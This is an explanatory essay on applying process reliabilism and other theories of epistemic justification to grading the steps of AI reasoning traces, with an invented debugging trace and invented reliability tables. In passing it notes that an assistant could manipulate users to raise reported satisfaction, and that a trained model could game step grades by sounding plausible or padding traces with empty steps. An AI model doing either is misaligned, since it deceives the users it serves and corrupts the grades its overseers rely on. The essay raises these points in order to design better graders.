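# Process reliabilism and epistemic justification as standards for grading reasoning steps

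## What it means to grade a reasoning step

Grading a reasoning step means judging one move in a chain of reasoning separately from whether the chain ends at the right answer. Teachers do this when they give marks for working. AI developers do it too, because current language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong one through good reasoning. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, offers several accounts of what makes an inference good. These accounts disagree, so a grader who follows one will sometimes pass a step that another grader would fail. The disagreement matters most in practice when nobody can check the final answer, because people must then rely mostly on the grades for the steps.

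### Traces, steps and supervision

A trace is the written sequence of steps that a model produces on the way to an answer. A step may make a claim, draw an inference or take an action, such as opening a file. Under outcome supervision, developers train the model, or select among its attempts, based on whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, they grade the individual steps and train or select based on those grades. The grader can be a person or a model, and a model trained to grade steps is called a process reward model.

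Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, formally distinguish outcome supervision from process supervision. Under outcome supervision, the model earns zero at every point before the end, where it earns R(x, y), a single score for its complete response y to the question x. A failed trace of forty steps therefore gets one score of zero, which doesn't show which steps went wrong. Under process supervision, the model earns a separate score at the end of each step, based on the question and everything it has written so far, and training increases the sum of these scores.

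In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems. A model that learned only from final answers and one that learned from human-written solutions got nearly the same share of answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), but the answer-trained model more often reached its right answers through faulty steps. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, a large set of human grades for single steps in mathematical solutions, and showed that process reward models can beat checking outcomes alone, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

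In 2026 developers use step scores to choose among candidate chains of reasoning and to check or guide the actions of AI agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses them to assign credit to individual steps while an agent trains. Step scoring has also spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to writing software tests, and *FaithMed* (2026) applies it to medical reasoning.

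### Four properties of a step

It is less clear what a step score measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", which could be two different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to consider both truth and progress toward the solution, by marking a step as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect or if nobody could get to the correct solution without undoing it.

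On grade-school arithmetic, the mixture does little harm because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the connection between steps and outcomes to be looser elsewhere. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may well raise the satisfaction they report, but the manipulation is still undesirable.

It helps to distinguish four properties, the first of which is truth. A conclusion's truth depends on the world, not on anything in the trace. If a model concludes that a patient has measles, the conclusion is true if the patient has measles, however the model reached it.

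In logic, an inference is valid when it is impossible for all its premises to be true and its conclusion false. A valid inference can still have a false premise and a false conclusion, as in "All primes are odd, 2 is a prime, so 2 is odd." Some AI researchers use the word more broadly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Here the word has its narrower, logical sense. Most reasoning outside mathematics is not valid in this sense and is not meant to be. For example, a doctor who infers an infection from a positive test knows that tests are sometimes wrong.

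A claim is justified when someone holds it on a good basis, whether or not it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, in which truth and justification are separate conditions and a belief must meet both to count as knowledge.

Graders can also assess whether a step is useful, meaning that it contributes to getting the correct final answer. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls this utility. A wild guess can be useful if it happens to lead the model toward the correct answer, while a careful, correct proof that 17 is prime is useless if the answer doesn't depend on that fact.

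A grader most needs to distinguish truth from justification, because a belief can have either without the other. Suppose a traveler reads on the departure board that the train leaves from platform 4, but the station moved it to platform 6 a minute ago and has not yet changed the board. The traveler's belief is false, but there is nothing wrong with how the traveler formed it. Goldman (1979) concluded in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a way of forming beliefs can confer justification without being perfect, so some justified beliefs are false.

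Goldman imagined the opposite case, a man called Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth "because of utterly confused reasoning". Nelson's belief is true, and being mathematical it could not have been false, but he has no justification for it. Uesato and colleagues found much the same thing in a language model's answer. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

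A grader with an answer key can at least reject every trace that ends in a wrong answer. The key doesn't catch traces like the face-mask example, which reach the right answer through a faulty step, and that is why Uesato and colleagues counted faulty steps only among right answers. Without the key, the grader no longer knows whether the final conclusion is true. The grader also can't judge whether a step is useful, because a step is useful only in relation to the correct answer. The grader can still check validity, which takes only the premises and the conclusion, but this helps with deductive steps and little else. For most steps in an ordinary investigation, justification is the only standard left.

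This fits Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb, which is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. However, their human annotators had the reference solution while grading, so we can't tell from their experiment how well people grade steps without one.

A grader who has neither a key nor a clear standard may well fall back on what sounds right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible-looking steps, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Rewarding only outcomes does not solve the problem either. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome-only training on chess and mathematics can improve performance while making the reasoning worse.

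### Two theories of justification

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it mostly yields truths. Goldman arrived at it by listing bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, and noticing that they all produce many errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly do not. He left the required degree of reliability vague because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold somewhere well above one half. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, or even be able to defend the belief. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it. A reliabilist would therefore grade a reasoning step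 by how often steps of its kind turn out to be true.

Internalism is the view that justification depends only on what is internal to the reasoner. For some internalists that means the reasoner's mental life, and for others only what the reasoner can reach by reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the view with two thinkers who are exactly alike internally. For an internalist, whatever one of them has justification to believe, the other does too, however different their surroundings. One well-known version is evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, define as the view that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. An internalist grader checks whether the reasons in the trace support the claim. How often similar reasoning has succeeded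 elsewhere matters only if it is part of the evidence.

In 1978, Roderick Firth introduced a further distinction between having good reasons for a belief and believing something for those reasons. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the example of a person who knows that Simon promised to be in and that he is a man of his word. This person has propositional justification for believing that Simon is probably home, because they have good reasons to believe it, even if the thought never occurs to them. To have doxastic justification, they must actually believe that Simon is probably home, and believe it for those reasons. Someone who has the reasons but believes it on a whim lacks doxastic justification. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

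A reasoner may start from the right reasons and still end up with an unjustified belief. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case by John Turri in which two jurors both know that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that eyewitnesses put him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty. The first juror sees that the facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. The second believes that they do because she read it in tea leaves. Both have propositional justification, but only the first juror's belief is justified.

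Someone who grades AI traces can also ask both whether the evidence in the trace supports the claim and whether the model used that evidence to reach the claim or wrote it down without relying on it. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects what the model relied on, and they point out that a faithful trace can still be wrong.

Goldman's reliabilism is mainly a theory of doxastic justification, because it is about what caused a belief, while many internalists concentrate on propositional justification. When a reliabilist and an internalist grade the same step differently, it may be partly because they are assessing different kinds of justification.

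All of these philosophers were writing about beliefs, and it is an open question whether language models have any. Grading doesn't require an answer, because it needs only claims that can be true or false and inferences from some claims to others. Goldman described a process as something that turns inputs into outputs, with beliefs as the outputs, and a grader can replace the beliefs with written claims. The question about basing then becomes a question about what led the model to write the claim. Some steps, such as recommendations, are neither true nor false, so the grader has to look at the claim behind them. For a recommendation, that is usually the claim that the recommended action will work.

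### The failing data job

The standards are easier to compare on a single case. In this invented one, someone asks an AI agent why a nightly data job fails, and the agent produces a trace of six steps:

1. The log shows that the job ran out of memory every night since 2 June.
2. The agent guesses that the input file has grown.
3. It finds that the file went from 2.0 to 2.1 GB, a 5% rise, and drops the guess.
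4. It notes a library upgrade on 2 June and concludes that the upgrade is the cause.
5. It asserts, without a test, that the upgrade doubled memory use per row.
6. It advises going back to the old version.

The upgrade is the cause, but the grader cannot know this. Someone could restore the old version and see what happens the next night, but suppose the grade is due before then, perhaps because it will decide whether the agent may touch the system at all.

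Step 1 is a report that the grader can compare with the log. Step 2 is a guess that the agent never asserts. Read literally, the guess is true, since the file did grow slightly. In step 3 the agent measures the file and gives up the guess. This inference is not deductively valid, because a job already within a few percent of its memory limit could fail on a file 5% larger, but it may still be reasonable.

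The differences between the four properties are clearest in step 4. The conclusion is true, but the inference is invalid because plenty of other things could have changed on 2 June. The step is useful because it gets the agent to the right answer. Of these three facts, the grader can establish only that the inference is invalid. A reliabilist and an internalist may well disagree about whether the agent was justified in its conclusion.

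Step 5 is unsupported, and the story doesn't show whether it is true. The upgrade could have used up the memory in some other way, for instance by failing to release it after each row. The advice in step 6 depends on the claim that the old version will stop the failures. Step 4 supports that claim without step 5, so a grader can fail the agent's explanation of how the upgrade caused the failures and still pass the advice.

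## How reliabilism grades an inference

Reliabilism is easiest to apply to a step like the first one in the data-job trace, where the agent reads a log and reports what is there. If the agent usually reads logs correctly, the report is justified. Inferences are harder to grade, because good reasoning from a false premise often leads to a false conclusion. Suppose an accountant adds a column of figures correctly, but the total is wrong because a colleague miscopied two of them. If we counted such errors against the method, addition would be an unreliable process wherever the figures were often wrong.

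### Goldman's two principles

Goldman saw this problem and dealt with it by separating processes that use other beliefs as inputs, such as reasoning, from processes that don't, such as perception. He gave a principle for each, which in slightly simplified form are:

- Base principle: if a belief results directly from a process that uses no other beliefs, and the process is reliable, then the belief is justified.
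- Recursive principle: if a belief results directly from a process that uses other beliefs, and the process is conditionally reliable, and those other beliefs are themselves justified, then the belief is justified.

A final clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. Conditional reliability is how often a kind of inference yields true conclusions when its premises are true. For inferences of type T, it is

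P(the conclusion is true | all the premises are true and the inference is of type T).

A valid form of argument scores 1. Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* gives the example of modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". An inference from a positive test to an infection scores less than 1, by an amount that depends on how accurate the test is and how common the infection is.

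Under the recursive principle, the grader checks the premises, then the premises of those premises, and so on, until reaching beliefs that don't get their justification from other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls these basic beliefs, and Goldman needed the base principle for them. He called his theory historical because a belief's standing depends on the entire history of how it came about. If a belief has more than one such history, a single good one is enough to justify it.

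### Which cases count, and how many must be true

Reliability is a rate, so it depends on which cases we count. On a frequency reading, the rate is the share of true beliefs among those the process actually produces in the long run. On a propensity reading, it also covers cases that could have come up but didn't. Goldman thought our ordinary idea of justification leaves the choice between them open, because we usually assume the two rates are about the same.

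A method's track record can be very different from its reliability, though. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question each day and tells the truth to the others. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor. Everything she has learned from him is true, but asking him is not a reliable way to find things out, since she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the line.

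A grader who looks only at a model's past traces could mistake luck like Jane's for reliability. The grader can guard against this by running the model again on altered versions of the problem and counting how often the same kind of step goes wrong, which would be hard to do with a person. The grader must still choose the alterations. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes counting either situations close to the actual one or situations where conditions are normal for the process. These can differ, since a situation with a corrupted log file might well be close to the actual one without being normal.

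Goldman left the required degree of reliability vague, and Tang suggests that it may vary with the context. But a grader who has to pass or fail a step needs a threshold. Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, uses an idea of Kenny Easwaran's to derive one from the values of true and false beliefs. Suppose that believing a truth has value R, believing a falsehood has value −W, and suspending judgment has value 0. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W).

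The threshold is 90% if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, and 95% if it does nineteen times as much. So a grader should probably be stricter with an agent about to change a live system than with one listing ideas for a person to check.

### Local grades and prefix grades

The recursive principle sets requirements for both the inference and its premises, so a step can meet one and fail the other. Goldman considered a person who reasons very soundly from a set of beliefs, some of them unjustified. He thought that knowledge requires the whole history of a belief to be sound, but he admitted the appeal of calling this person's conclusion justified, since the person did as well as anyone could from that starting point. He named the latter view "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism".

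A grader of traces can record both by giving each step two grades. The local grade is the chance that the step is correct if the steps before it are correct. The prefix grade is the chance that the trace has no errors up to and including that step. The accountant's total would get a high local grade and a low prefix grade.

The two grades differ greatly in a long trace. Suppose a trace has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct given that all the earlier ones are. The chance that the first two are both correct is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. This doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each 95% already takes the earlier steps as correct. With fourteen steps, the chance would fall below one half. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten steps right, the model would need to get each one right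 about 99.5% of the time.

Goldman's principles don't account for this decline. With a threshold of 90%, each of the ten steps is reliable enough and rests on justified premises, so the tenth conclusion is justified too, despite a 40% chance of an error in at least one step. Goldman conceded this in a note, but replied that he was describing our ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing the problem, and that a more ambitious theory could have stronger principles. Someone grading an AI system has no reason to stick to the ordinary idea, and should multiply the reliabilities of the steps. The product is a cautious estimate of the probability that the final answer is true, since a trace containing an error can still reach the right answer, as the face-mask calculation did.

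Here are both grades for the data-job trace, with invented rates for each kind of step. Step 2 has no grade because it is only a guess.

| Step | Local grade | Prefix grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The job has run out of memory since 2 June | 99% | 99% |
| 3. The file's growth is not the cause | 95% | 94% |
| 4. The upgrade is the cause | 80% | 75% |
| 5. The upgrade doubled memory use per row | 30% | 23% |
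| 6. Going back to the old version will stop the failures | 95% | 21% |

Step 4 gets a middling local grade because a change made on the day the trouble started is often but not always the cause. Step 5 gets a poor grade because the agent tested nothing. Step 6 is a good inference, since removing the cause of a failure usually stops it.

The 21% for step 6 is misleading for someone deciding whether to follow the advice, because most of the drop comes from step 5, which the advice doesn't rest on. In Goldman's theory, a belief's justification depends only on the beliefs and processes that led to it. If we leave out step 5 and assume that step 6 has the same local grade without it, the figure for the advice is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 71%. The 21% is the right figure for someone who wants to rely on the whole trace, including the explanation of what the upgrade did.

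With a 90% threshold, step 4 fails and so step 6 does too, although nothing is wrong with the inference in step 6. With a 75% threshold, every step that the advice depends on passes, so the advice is justified by Goldman's principles, even though its overall chance of 71% is below the 75% required of each step.

### Labels that stop at the first error

Developers often label traces with only a form of the prefix grade. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. They label prefixes rather than single steps, and once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix counts as wrong too. The labels therefore hold exactly as much information as the position of the first error. They label this way because later steps inherit the error, which they say makes the correctness of those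 steps "ill-defined".

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the same convention because they think what counts as a correct step may become ambiguous after the first mistake. In their training formula, a trace that first goes wrong at step j adds one term for step j being wrong, one for each earlier step being right, and none for the steps after j.

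The convention is practical because a model can learn to find first errors without labels for individual steps. Jia and colleagues trained process reward models on mathematical solutions, using only whether each final answer was right. They tested the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark that marks the first wrong step in each solution or records that there is none. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2 on a score that combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, compared with 38.1 for the best rival method that learns from outcomes. Gadetsky and colleagues used neither step labels nor answers. They trained their model on a language model's probabilities for where the first error lies, and on ProcessBench it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model acting directly as a judge.

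First-error labels also suit mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins a solution. Later steps still have a correctness of their own, which conditional reliability defines as how often steps of this kind are right when their premises are right. The objection to grading later steps is more serious when the false premise is mathematical. If a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 10 to get 64, it is hard to say what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54, because it couldn't be. But the grader only needs to know that the model adds correctly when it starts from correct numbers.

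If the first error in a forty-step trace is at step 3, these labels give no information about the last thirty-seven steps. A model that made one mistake and then reasoned flawlessly gets the same labels as one that wrote nonsense after its mistake. The labels also don't show whether a later step relied on the mistake. In the data-job trace, a strict labeler would put the first error at step 4, because a matching date doesn't prove a cause, and a more lenient one would put it at step 5. Both would then dismiss the advice in step 6, the lenient one because of a claim the advice doesn't depend on.

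Jia and colleagues acknowledge another problem with learning from final answers. When a flawed trace happens to reach the right answer, their method treats every step in it as correct. Other developers instead label a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer.

### Conclusions that could not have been false

Mathematics also causes trouble for the idea of reliability. Suppose a model reasons that 97 is not divisible by 2 or 5 and must therefore be prime. The reasoning is bad, but 97 is necessarily prime, so if we describe the process as "concluding that 97 is prime", it can never go wrong. Counting possible cases as well as actual ones doesn't help, since 97 is prime in all of them. Goldman's Nelson believed a mathematical truth through confused reasoning, and his process also counts as perfectly reliable if we describe it this way.

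We can measure the reliability of the model's rule by varying the problem. Of the 40 whole numbers below 100 that are not divisible by 2 or 5, only 23 are prime, so the rule is right 57.5% of the time over that range. This is far too low to justify the step about 97.

Goldman warned that if a type of process has only one instance, its actual frequency of truth can only be 0% or 100%. He suggested that types should be content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any subject. This excludes his example of believing whatever the Pope asserts. Goldman thought we would not regard such beliefs as justified even if the Pope were infallible. The restriction also excludes types as narrow as "concluding that 97 is prime", but many types remain, and a wider or narrower type can have a very different error rate.

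Varying the problem doesn't catch steps that are trivially true. Dunn imagines seeing a tiger running toward him and forming only the belief that either a tiger is running toward him or it isn't. A person who thought like this would be reliable but still in danger. If developers rewarded a model for the average of its local grades, it could similarly raise its reward by adding empty steps. Nine empty steps at 100% and one coin flip at 50% average 95%, the same as ten real steps at 95% each. But the padded trace has a 50% chance of being free of errors, compared with about 60% for the other. Multiplying the grades removes the reward for padding, though the empty steps remain uninformative.

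Premises can be irrelevant even when the conclusion could have been false. Suppose a model infers from a full moon that it won't rain in the Atacama Desert tomorrow. The conclusion is nearly always true when the moon is full, so the inference has high conditional reliability. But an inference from a half moon would be just as reliable. A grader can detect such cases by checking whether the conclusion is true less often when the premises are false.

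Conditional reliability may be the wrong notion for inference. *Dependent reliability* (2022) argues that Goldman's version has serious problems and that philosophers should reinterpret it as "dependent" reliability. The paper also proposes that the processes it covers can take inputs other than beliefs. That would suit AI agents, which often start a step from a file, a program's output or a guess. In step 3 of the data-job trace, for example, the agent tests a guess that it never asserted.

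### Steps that express a degree of confidence

Models often hedge. The agent could have written that the upgrade is 80% likely to be the cause, instead of writing that it is the cause. Philosophers call a degree of confidence like this a credence. A credence of 80% is neither true nor false, so Goldman's definition of reliability doesn't apply to it directly.

Tang shows that the simplest repair, checking whether the claims that the model thought more likely than not turned out to be true, is not enough. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but we give rain a 51% chance every day for a month, and it rains every day. Our forecasts pass this check every time, but our confidence is unjustified because it should have been much higher.

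Two well-known measures do better. Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of claims that are true. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim given 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

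Dunn uses a birdwatching example to argue that calibration is the better measure of reliability. One process detects a blue patch in a tree and gives a 95% chance that it is a blue jay, and it is a blue jay 95% of the time. Another detects a red patch and gives a 70% chance that it is a cardinal, and it is a cardinal 70% of the time, because berries are red too. A third is the blue jay process with its confidence cut to 60%, although the bird is still there 95% of the time. The Brier score adds a calibration term to a refinement term, which is small when the claims at each level of confidence are nearly all true or nearly all false.

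| Process | Confidence | Share true | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Blue jay, underconfident | 60% | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

The underconfident process gets a better Brier score than the cardinal process. Dunn finds this absurd, since the cardinal process is exactly as confident as it should be and the underconfident process is off by 35 percentage points. He concludes that a process's reliability is its calibration, measured over nearby possible cases as well as actual ones.

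Measuring reliability by calibration has a drawback, which Dunn illustrates with two methods of diagnosing broken fingers. One assigns a 70% chance of a break to every patient with a swollen finger. The other also uses pain, assigning 50% to patients with little pain and 90% to those with a lot. If these figures match the real rates, both methods are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the second, which distinguishes between patients. Dunn agrees that it is better, but says this is because it is more informative, not more reliable.

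Tang sees problems with calibration, with Brier scores, and with the idea that a credence should match the objective probability of the claim. An all-knowing being would be certain of every truth, even those that had only a moderate chance of coming true, and Tang sees no reason to call its certainty unjustified. He prefers a reliabilism with evidentialist elements. As Pettigrew presents it, a credence is justified if it matches the probability of the claim given the grounds the credence is based on. Tang adds that the two must still match when we include any other grounds the person has. Someone who draws a white ball from an urn that is half white can't justify a 50% credence that the ball is white by considering only the number printed on it.

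Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, with some repairs, count exactly the same credences as justified. His complaint is that neither explains why anyone should want a justified credence, and he looks for the explanation in accuracy. If a claim has probability p given the grounds, the expected Brier score of a credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on x, and it is smallest when x equals p. Matching the probability is worthwhile because it gives the greatest accuracy the grounds allow.

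The formula also explains why the cardinal process got a worse Brier score in Dunn's bird example: it had a harder question. The term p(1 − p) depends on how much the grounds settle the question, and a red patch settles less than a blue one. If two models answer the same questions from the same grounds, this term is the same for both, and the model whose confidence better matches p gets the better Brier score in the long run. A grader can therefore use Brier scores to compare models on a shared set of problems, but shouldn't use them to compare steps that address different questions.

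Hedging would make a difference for step 4. If inferences from matching dates are right 80% of the time, "the upgrade is the cause" fails at a threshold of 90%, while "there is an 80% chance that the upgrade is the cause" expresses the right level of confidence. But hedges can be calibrated and still uninformative. Dunn and Pettigrew both note that anyone who gives 50% to every claim and to its negation is perfectly calibrated. A grader also can't judge calibration from a single 80% estimate. The grader needs many hedged steps on problems with known answers, and must decide which of them are similar enough to step 4 to count.

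## Choosing the type of process whose reliability counts

To say how reliable step 4 of the data-job trace is, a grader first has to decide which other inferences to count with it. The inference happened only once, so its reliability has to be measured by the success rate of a type of inference it belongs to. But every inference belongs to many types, and their success rates can differ widely. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right type the generality problem.

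Weatherson (2012) gives an example in *The Temporal Generality Problem*. Someone reads in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believes it. We could describe the process as coming to believe that Obama is the president, which in 2012 was very reliable. We could also describe it as believing something because it was in The Onion, which is very unreliable, or because it was in a newspaper, which is reliable. Until we choose a description, we can't use reliabilism to determine whether the belief is justified.

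### The maple tree

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made the best-known case that there is no principled way to choose the type of process. In their example, Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, but the process that produced it belongs to several types. It is a case of vision, of judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and even of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, because a window pane is solid. The last type is mostly unreliable, since few solid obstructions are transparent.

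Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. The rule for choosing types must be principled, so that nobody can pick a type case by case to get the verdict they already favor. They compare picking types this way to explaining horse races by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse, and deciding after the race which type was suitable. The rule must also give defensible verdicts, matching more reliable types to better-justified beliefs. Finally, it must keep to the spirit of reliabilism. A theory with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give good verdicts, but it would be evidentialism stated in reliabilist terms.

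Conee and Feldman looked in common sense, science and context for a rule that picks out the type of process whose reliability counts. They found none and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Common-sense types are too broad. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific types are too numerous, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. Context doesn't help if the person judging has the wrong process in mind. Jones may dismiss Smith's belief about a bird because Smith only glimpsed it in poor light, when Smith actually recognized its song.

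Feldman described two opposite mistakes, choosing a type that is too narrow (the single-case problem) or too broad (the no-distinction problem). Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* illustrates both with someone who infers that he is writing a certain essay. The type "inferring that one is writing this essay on January 1 at noon" has only one member, so its reliability can only be 100% or 0%, as Goldman had warned. The type "inferring" also includes hasty generalizations and outright fallacies, so all inferences come out equally justified.

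A grader has no duty to keep to the spirit of reliabilism, as the third condition requires, but has a practical reason to do so. If one of the types is "well-supported causal claim", the grader must judge how well supported a step is before looking up the type's reliability rate, so the rate adds little to that judgment.

### Four rates for one step

The earlier table of local grades simply assumed a rate of 80% for step 4. Suppose instead that the grader has records of 10,000 inferences by the same model, all from true premises and on problems with known answers. Suppose also that the threshold is 80%, which is right if a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good. These figures are invented too:

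| Type that includes step 4 | Right | Rate | 95% interval | Verdict at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences by this model | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | 89–91% | Pass |
| Causal claims in debugging | 300 of 400 | 75% | 71–79% | Fail |
| Causal claims from timing alone | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–70% | Fail |
| This inference alone | 1 of 1 | 100% | 3–100% | Pass |

As the type gets narrower, the step passes, fails, fails again and then passes, though the step itself stays the same. The first row has the no-distinction problem, because most of the 10,000 inferences are probably routine ones like reading a number off a log. The last row has the single-case problem, and a grader without an answer key can't use it because they can't know that the one case was a success.

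The third row fits step 4 better than the other middle row. The 400 debugging claims include the 40 timing claims, and 278 of the other 360 were right, or 77%. The 75% therefore mostly describes claims that rest on more than a shared date. But the third row has only 40 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A grader needs about 250 cases to estimate a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points, and fewer cases remain each time the type is narrowed.

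Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that if the choice of type stays open, a reliabilist might decide by intuition whether a belief is justified, pick a type whose reliability fits that verdict, and then cite that type as the explanation. A developer who wanted the agent approved could likewise quote the 90% figure. The simplest protection is to fix the types before anyone looks at the steps.

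### Splitting a type until the rate stops changing

James Beebe proposed a rule in 2004 that sounds like ordinary statistical good sense. He first requires all members of a type to solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same method, on the same kind of cognitive system. Many types still meet this condition, so he then picks the broadest one that is homogeneous. A type T is homogeneous if no further feature F makes a difference to the chance of a true belief:

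P(true belief | T and F) = P(true belief | T).

People see better in good light and at close range, so seeing is not homogeneous, and the type has to include the light and the distance. It doesn't have to include the day of the week, which doesn't affect how well people see.

Dutant and Olsson (2013) proved in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that the rule fails as stated. We can split any type that produces both true and false beliefs into its true cases and its false cases. The rate of true beliefs is 100% in the first part and 0% in the second, so the original type was not homogeneous. Only types with a rate of 100% or 0% can pass Beebe's test, so every true belief comes out justified and every false belief unjustified. For step 4, we would split the 40 timing claims into the 22 right ones and the 18 wrong ones, and group the step with the 22.

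A grader without an answer key can't do this, because they don't know which group step 4 belongs to. Wesley Salmon had built the same restriction into his account of the reference class problem, the question of which class of events to use when estimating the chance of a single one. He allowed only classes that we can pick out without referring to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson agree that this blocks their proof, but they raise a different objection. Suppose Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This method is bad, but it will often give the right answer where there are many maples. We can specify that Smith is "in the vicinity of maples" without referring to the outcome, and being there changes how often his method succeeds, so the amended rule would credit him with a reliable process. They conclude that the rule measures how likely the belief is to be true in the circumstances,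 not whether it is justified.

How a grader should treat this objection depends on the purpose of the grade. If nearly all failures at this company come from upgrades, the claim in step 4 is more likely to be true, so someone deciding whether to act on it should take that into account. Someone grading the step to train the model should give credit for that fact only if the agent used it in its reasoning. Kampa's repair of Beebe's rule is closer to the second purpose. It ignores any split that leaves the problem, the method and the kind of system unchanged, so splitting by date or by truth no longer counts.

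Dutant and Olsson also show that repeated splitting can end at different types, depending on which feature comes first. Suppose a model makes four causal claims, and the only wrong one is the one it made without reading the change log or running a test. Splitting by the change log first ends at "claims made after reading the log", while splitting by testing first ends at "claims made after a test". A claim made after both belongs to two equally broad homogeneous types. This is a problem for a theory that is supposed to pick out a single type, but not for a grader, because the two types have the same rate. By the definition of homogeneity, each type's rate must equal the rate of the claims that belong to both.

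The larger difficulty for a grader is knowing when a split matters. Before step 4, the agent had ruled out one other cause, the growth of the input file. Suppose it had also ruled out another cause in 12 of the 40 timing claims and was right in 9 of those (75%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap about this large roughly one time in six, so a cautious grader would keep the 40 together for now and collect more cases of both kinds.

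### Sorting by method or by evidence

Lyons looks to cognitive psychology for the types. He holds that the relevant type is the complete algorithm together with the values of all the parameters that made a difference. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. For example, looking up the answer in a large table, adding one number repeatedly, and using the digit-by-digit method from school are three algorithms for multiplying two numbers. A parameter is a general psychological variable, such as attention, arousal or the contrast of an image, that affects processing across a wide range of inputs.

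This is narrower than everyday types, since reasoning while drunk and reasoning while sober can use the same algorithm. But it is still broader than a single case. Lyons notes that psychologists debate whether people recognize faces by a different process from other objects, but none thinks that recognizing ukuleles takes a different process from recognizing candles.

Sorting by method also handles a case that Conee and Feldman used against very narrow types. Smith and Jones both look at a leaf whose number of notches is unique to elms, and both conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, his "tree number", and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If the type is "concluding that a tree is an elm from exactly that look", both men are perfectly reliable. If the type is the method each man used, Jones's belief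 is grouped with his other numerological beliefs, and that method is unreliable.

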